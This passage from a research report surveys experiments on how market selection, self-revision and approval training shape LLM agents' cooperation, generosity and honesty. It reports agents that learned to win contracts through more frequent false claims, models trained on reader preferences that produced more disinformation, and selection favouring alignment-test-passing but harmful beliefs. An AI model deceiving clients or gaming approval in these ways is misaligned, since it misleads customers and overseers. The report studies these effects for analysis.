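Hadfield and Koh describe a similar "preference selection game" for AI, in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. A person often does best with an agent that is less eager to reach a deal. A human negotiator with exactly the right degree of stubbornness is hard to find, but a company can give an AI almost any preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom in which agents destroy the gains from trade.

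Suppose two companies' agents divide $100. Ordinary agents split it evenly. A tough agent insists on $60, which an ordinary agent accepts, but two tough agents never reach a deal. The two designs earn the same when 20% of agents are tough, and companies then average $48. Now suppose companies can make agents tough enough to insist on $90. The two designs then earn the same when 80% of agents are tough, at which point 64% of negotiations fail and companies average only $18. The wider choice of preferences leaves every company worse off, even though each chose sensibly.

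Deliberate choice does not always lead to toughness. In the effort game, it leads to the same preferences as blind selection. Suppose company i chooses its agent's α_i, knowing that the other side's agent has α_j and will see the choice. By the earlier calculation, its best choice is the one at which its agent's concern matches the value of the other side's response:

α_i·y_j = y_i·m(1 + α_j)/2.

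If both companies do this, their agents' efforts are equal and α = m/(2 − m), as under selection. A rare newcomer among residents and a company facing a known rival have the same problem, which is to do as well as possible against an opponent whose preferences are fixed but whose effort responds.

Planning is much faster than selection, though. If each type's share grew every month in proportion to its payoff, agents with α = 1/3 would need about 80 years to grow from 1% to half of a self-interested population, because their initial payoff advantage is only 0.4%. Companies that each chose the best response to their rivals' last design would raise α from 0 to 0.26, then 0.32, then 0.33 in three redesigns.

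The two processes can differ when there are only a few companies. Selection on relative success can then reward an agent for harming rivals, as in the example of the four delivery firms, but a company that wants only to maximize its own profit has no reason to choose such an agent.

When preferences are hidden and matching is random, both blind selection and deliberate choice lead to α = 0. But a company that plans ahead has two other options.

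A company can pay to make its agent's preferences visible, for example through a certificate. With m = 0.5, a company surrounded by self-interested agents would gain less than 0.5% from this, so the certificate would have to be very cheap. A company can also lie about its agent's preferences. If all other companies use agents with α = 1/3 and believe that it does too, a company that secretly uses a self-interested agent earns 0.473 instead of 0.469. If every company did this, nobody would believe the claims, and every company would earn 0.444 again.

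When preferences are hidden, it also matters who chooses them. In the earlier trading platform example with σ = 0.4, a developer that wants its users to earn as much as possible would give its model an α of 0.4, but a single deployer would do best by secretly setting its own copy's α to 0. The developer would therefore need to limit what deployers can change.

Foresight helps only if companies aim at the right target. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three kinds of AI: one that evolves by selection alone, one that passes on what it learns, and one that also generates and tests variants of itself. The third adapts fastest when learning is effective enough. But if it tests the variants against the wrong target, searching through more of them only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

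In their model, a line of agents grows fastest if it divides itself between two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Suppose one action succeeds 80% of the time, but the test treats both as equally likely to succeed. The agents quickly settle on an even split, and their line then grows about 18% less per generation than it could. A retailer that tests refund agents only on this month's refund costs would make a similar mistake. Better search tools would help it find a very guarded agent sooner, but the test would never show how many honest customers had left.

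## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

A retailer's refund agents can become less generous in several ways. The retailer may run many agents, shut down those that lose money and copy those that make money. A single agent may review its own results and rewrite its instructions. A developer may train the underlying model on the replies that got the best ratings. Only the first of these, selection among agents, directly matches the indirect evolutionary approach, in which payoffs change how common each disposition is, although people often call all of them evolution.

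Suppose half of a retailer's agents pay 90% of claims and the other half pay 50%, for an average of 70%. If the retailer replaces the stricter half with copies of the more generous half, the average rises to 90%, although no surviving agent has changed its behaviour. Learning or training changes the agent itself, usually in the direction that the agent or its developer was aiming for. Selection can also spread traits that nobody was aiming for.

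### A market the agents knew nothing about

The cleanest test of selection comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their system prompts differed. In each round, all 20 had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

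Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, the experimenters fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. In another, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Any agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation". The agents did not know the payment rule, had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not learn or plan.

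| Condition (ten runs each) | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Breaking even was hard in both markets at first. With fines, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, so one that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units a round and had slightly more than a 50% chance of going bankrupt within four rounds. With the token charge, an agent could use at most 100 tokens and still break even. The average agent was still using more than that after 25 rounds, so the population had probably not finished changing.

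The neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. Any change in this condition must come from chance or from the way Claude rewrites prompts. Accuracy and length both rose. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, but Claude may tend to write prompts that encourage more working.

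Comparing the first and last rounds may therefore overstate the effect of selection in the market with fines and understate it in the market with the token charge. Compared with the neutral condition's final accuracy of 67%, fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and the token charge lowered it by 57. Token use with fines did not clearly differ from token use in the neutral condition. The comparison with the neutral condition is imperfect because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average, so Claude had fewer chances to change the prompts in that market.

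### Selection on one trait moves another

Nobody penalised accuracy in the market with the token charge. It collapsed because agents that write out their working get more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. Following Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold's 1983 work, we can write the change in average accuracy over a generation as

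Δa = V·β_a + C·β_t.

Here β_a and β_t measure how strongly accuracy and token use each affect an agent's success, V is the inherited variation in accuracy, and C is the inherited covariance between the two traits. In the market with the token charge, β_a is zero and β_t is negative. Because C is positive, accuracy falls.

A refund agent that checks purchase histories will usually write more, and so cost more to run, than one that pays everybody or refuses everybody. A retailer that keeps the agents that cost least to run could therefore lose the one that treats honest customers best, without deciding to treat them worse. If the retailer also counts refunds as a cost, only the agent that refuses everybody will survive.

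Traits that selection has removed may be hard to restore. In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder. One late prompt described its agent as "a silent calculator". In the market with fines, about five founding lines survived on average.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, found a similar effect in a numerical simulation without language models. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher test scores left more copies. When score and value were unrelated, a quarter of the possible beliefs were harmful but did well on the test, and selection raised their share to about 35%. When score and value matched perfectly, no such beliefs remained.

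### Cooperation across generations

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never dealt with one another or with customers, so they had no opportunity to be generous. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had tested generosity earlier, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, by having groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game. In each round, one member of a pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how generous a partner had recently been, and how generous that partner's partners had been before that.

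After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more, those built on GPT-4o gave less, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. Cooperation among the Claude agents grew in only three of five runs. In those three, agents initially gave at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Cooperation may therefore grow only if initial giving is above some threshold.

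It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that didn't survive. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less so. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition to separate this tendency from selection. They also told the agents that the best half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection.

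Later experiments copied dispositions more directly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extended a 2025 study by Richard Willis and colleagues to four newer models. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and turned them into code. Twelve players then went through a Moran process. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another player, until all twelve had the same attitude.

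From an equal start, cooperation was the most common result in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. The successful strategies cooperated conditionally. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 a round when playing each other. Against aggressive strategies, they earned 1.07 and their opponents earned 1.08, so the cooperative strategies must have stopped cooperating soon after their opponents defected.

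Mistakes weakened this protection. When each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, aggressive strategies took over more often in all twelve combinations. Asking models to criticise and improve their strategies could have the same effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs that ended in aggression rose from 2% to 23%. However, the improved aggressive strategies were much milder, cooperating only 16 percentage points less often than the cooperative ones, compared with 56 points before.

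### When the group is larger

Generosity did much worse when agents interacted in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that was based on one of three models and told to be either "collective" or "selfish". Users could copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more, which is close to a market in which companies imitate profitable rivals.

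The assistants played the public goods game and two others. In the collective risk game, at least half of them had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, they had to limit what they took from a shared resource to keep it from running out. The table shows averages at the end of the simulations, with welfare scaled from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
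|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective assistants, which then do well together. The payoffs of the public goods game may be another reason collective assistants do better in small groups. A contribution costs 1, and the group shares a return of 2 equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net cost of contributing is almost twice as high in the larger group. Assistants also saw only how many members had cooperated, so they could not withhold help from a particular defector.

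A refund agent can usually treat each customer differently, but if customers can keep opening new accounts, the agent is in much the same position as a member of a large anonymous group.

Institutions can change what selection favours. *CoopEval* (2026) applied replicator dynamics to a mixture of language models in several social dilemmas and added mechanisms such as contracts. With these mechanisms, selection raised cooperation to between 90% and 100%. In one example, a Qwen model earned the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common but finished second from last after selection, perhaps because it depended on partners that later became rare.

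### Agents that revise their own constitutions

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) draws directly on the preference-evolution research described in this report. In the experiment, AI agents ran 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Two farms had to trade to make beer. Each farm then decided how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in growth. Every agent had a written constitution that its trading partner could read before agreeing to trade, so preferences were fully visible.

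Each round, 40 farms closed. Farms that had invested more were likelier to win the vacant places, and each new farm inherited the winner's constitution. Agents also revised their constitutions after every round, and a quarter of farms had one principle rewritten at random. Chassang ran the simulation ten times, for 100 rounds each, with each of four starting constitutions:

- Altruists gave humans at least half their beer and traded with anyone.
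- Altruistic enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to giving at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also refused partners that were not similarly selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers gave less when their partner did not share, and relaxed their trading rules when the average share given to humans fell below 40%.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
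|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Unconditional generosity disappeared fastest. The pragmatic agents gave the most, although there is only moderate evidence that they gave more than the other enforcers. Generosity declined under all four constitutions, and in the last 20 rounds the first three groups gave humans about 6% of their beer.

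In theory, a population of norm enforcers can keep out any rare newcomer by refusing to trade with it, but repeated changes can still gradually reduce the enforcers' share. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, while selfish farms trade among themselves. If u is the selfish share of farms, selfish farms can invest an average of u and enforcers 0.5(1 − u). Enforcers therefore grow faster only while they make up more than two-thirds of farms. Starting from nothing, selfish farms need to reach only a third of the population by chance to gain the advantage, half the share that enforcers would need.

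Chassang derives the effect of this asymmetry when changes are rare and equally likely in both directions. With ten farms, the population would spend only about 0.2% of its time as enforcers. In theory, pragmatic enforcers avoid this problem by behaving selfishly while in the minority.

The experiment combines selection with learning. Agents revised their constitutions to become more productive, which could have weakened the sharing rules even if every farm had grown at the same rate. The main experiment has no neutral condition to show how much each process contributed. Humans in this economy never give anything back, so generosity only reduces an agent's resources, whereas a refund can bring a customer back to a store.

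### One agent learning to win

Agents that rewrite their own strategies can change their behaviour without any selection among agents. In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two AI agents competed for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the agents' claims. Another copy of GPT-4o compared those claims with the facts. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

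When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 52% to 68%. Even before any revision, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test this. No agent died out or passed its strategy to another, and they did not add a few honest agents to a population of deceivers. The experiment shows that, after one review, an agent can learn to win with more deception.

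The experiment also provides little evidence about how well honesty would do. When the researchers steered the revisions towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, and its false claims appeared in fewer turns. But with this steering, Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision, so they were still far from honest. The client never saw the finished work and could not refuse to rehire an agent that had lied, so deception had no later consequences.

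### Training a model for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied training by a developer. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers each chose one, and El and Zou trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

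The table shows some of the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Type of harm | Messages with this harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1%, 6.4% |
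| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. Some of the percentage increases are small in absolute terms because the starting rates were low. For example, the 14% rise in misrepresentation by Llama amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou pair this rise with a 6.3% sales gain in their summary, but their detailed results show that the two figures came from different training methods.

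People also preferred the trained model's writing, choosing the trained version of Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But the readers judged only the description. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product information did not mention. A customer who bought the case and found it was hard plastic might return it and not shop there again. The training did not account for this possibility.

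Training a refund agent this way could encourage the empty promises described earlier. A market could then select between agents that developers had trained differently, but El and Zou did not study that step.

### The experiment nobody has run

As of early December 2026, no experiment appears to have put generous and guarded agents under selection with human customers who could both exploit them and return. The experiments with people described earlier measured exploitation, but their results did not determine which AI designs survived. The selection experiments in this section had no human customers.

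Two other studies come close. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) examined markets where an expert, such as a car mechanic, knows better than the customer what the customer needs. It compared human experts with AI experts that had self-interested, inequality-averse or efficiency-seeking preferences. About 15–20% of human experts chose to overcharge. Without institutions to restrain them, AI experts with inequality-averse or efficiency-seeking preferences treated customers more honestly than human experts did. But in these markets the expert is the one who can exploit the customer, and the researchers assigned the AI experts' preferences.

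*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online sellers under financial pressure. When only reputation restrained the sellers, their dishonest sales brought in about 3–4% of profits. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher platform fees or debt, but worked less well in a price war.

Hadfield and Koh say that economists have the tools to answer the important question of how competition shapes the AI agents that companies train and deploy. Researchers could test this directly by using Pilgrim and colleagues' rules for replacing agents, including the neutral condition, and paying people to shop at competing stores over several weeks. Some shoppers would receive faulty goods, and all of them could make false claims, share what worked and change stores.

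The timing of replacements would matter a great deal, because the income from goodwill arrives late. In the earlier example with 10% false claims, the average concession costs $13 and eventually brings in $16.20. It breaks even only once about 80% of that income has arrived, so the experimenters would need to wait until then before removing unprofitable agents.
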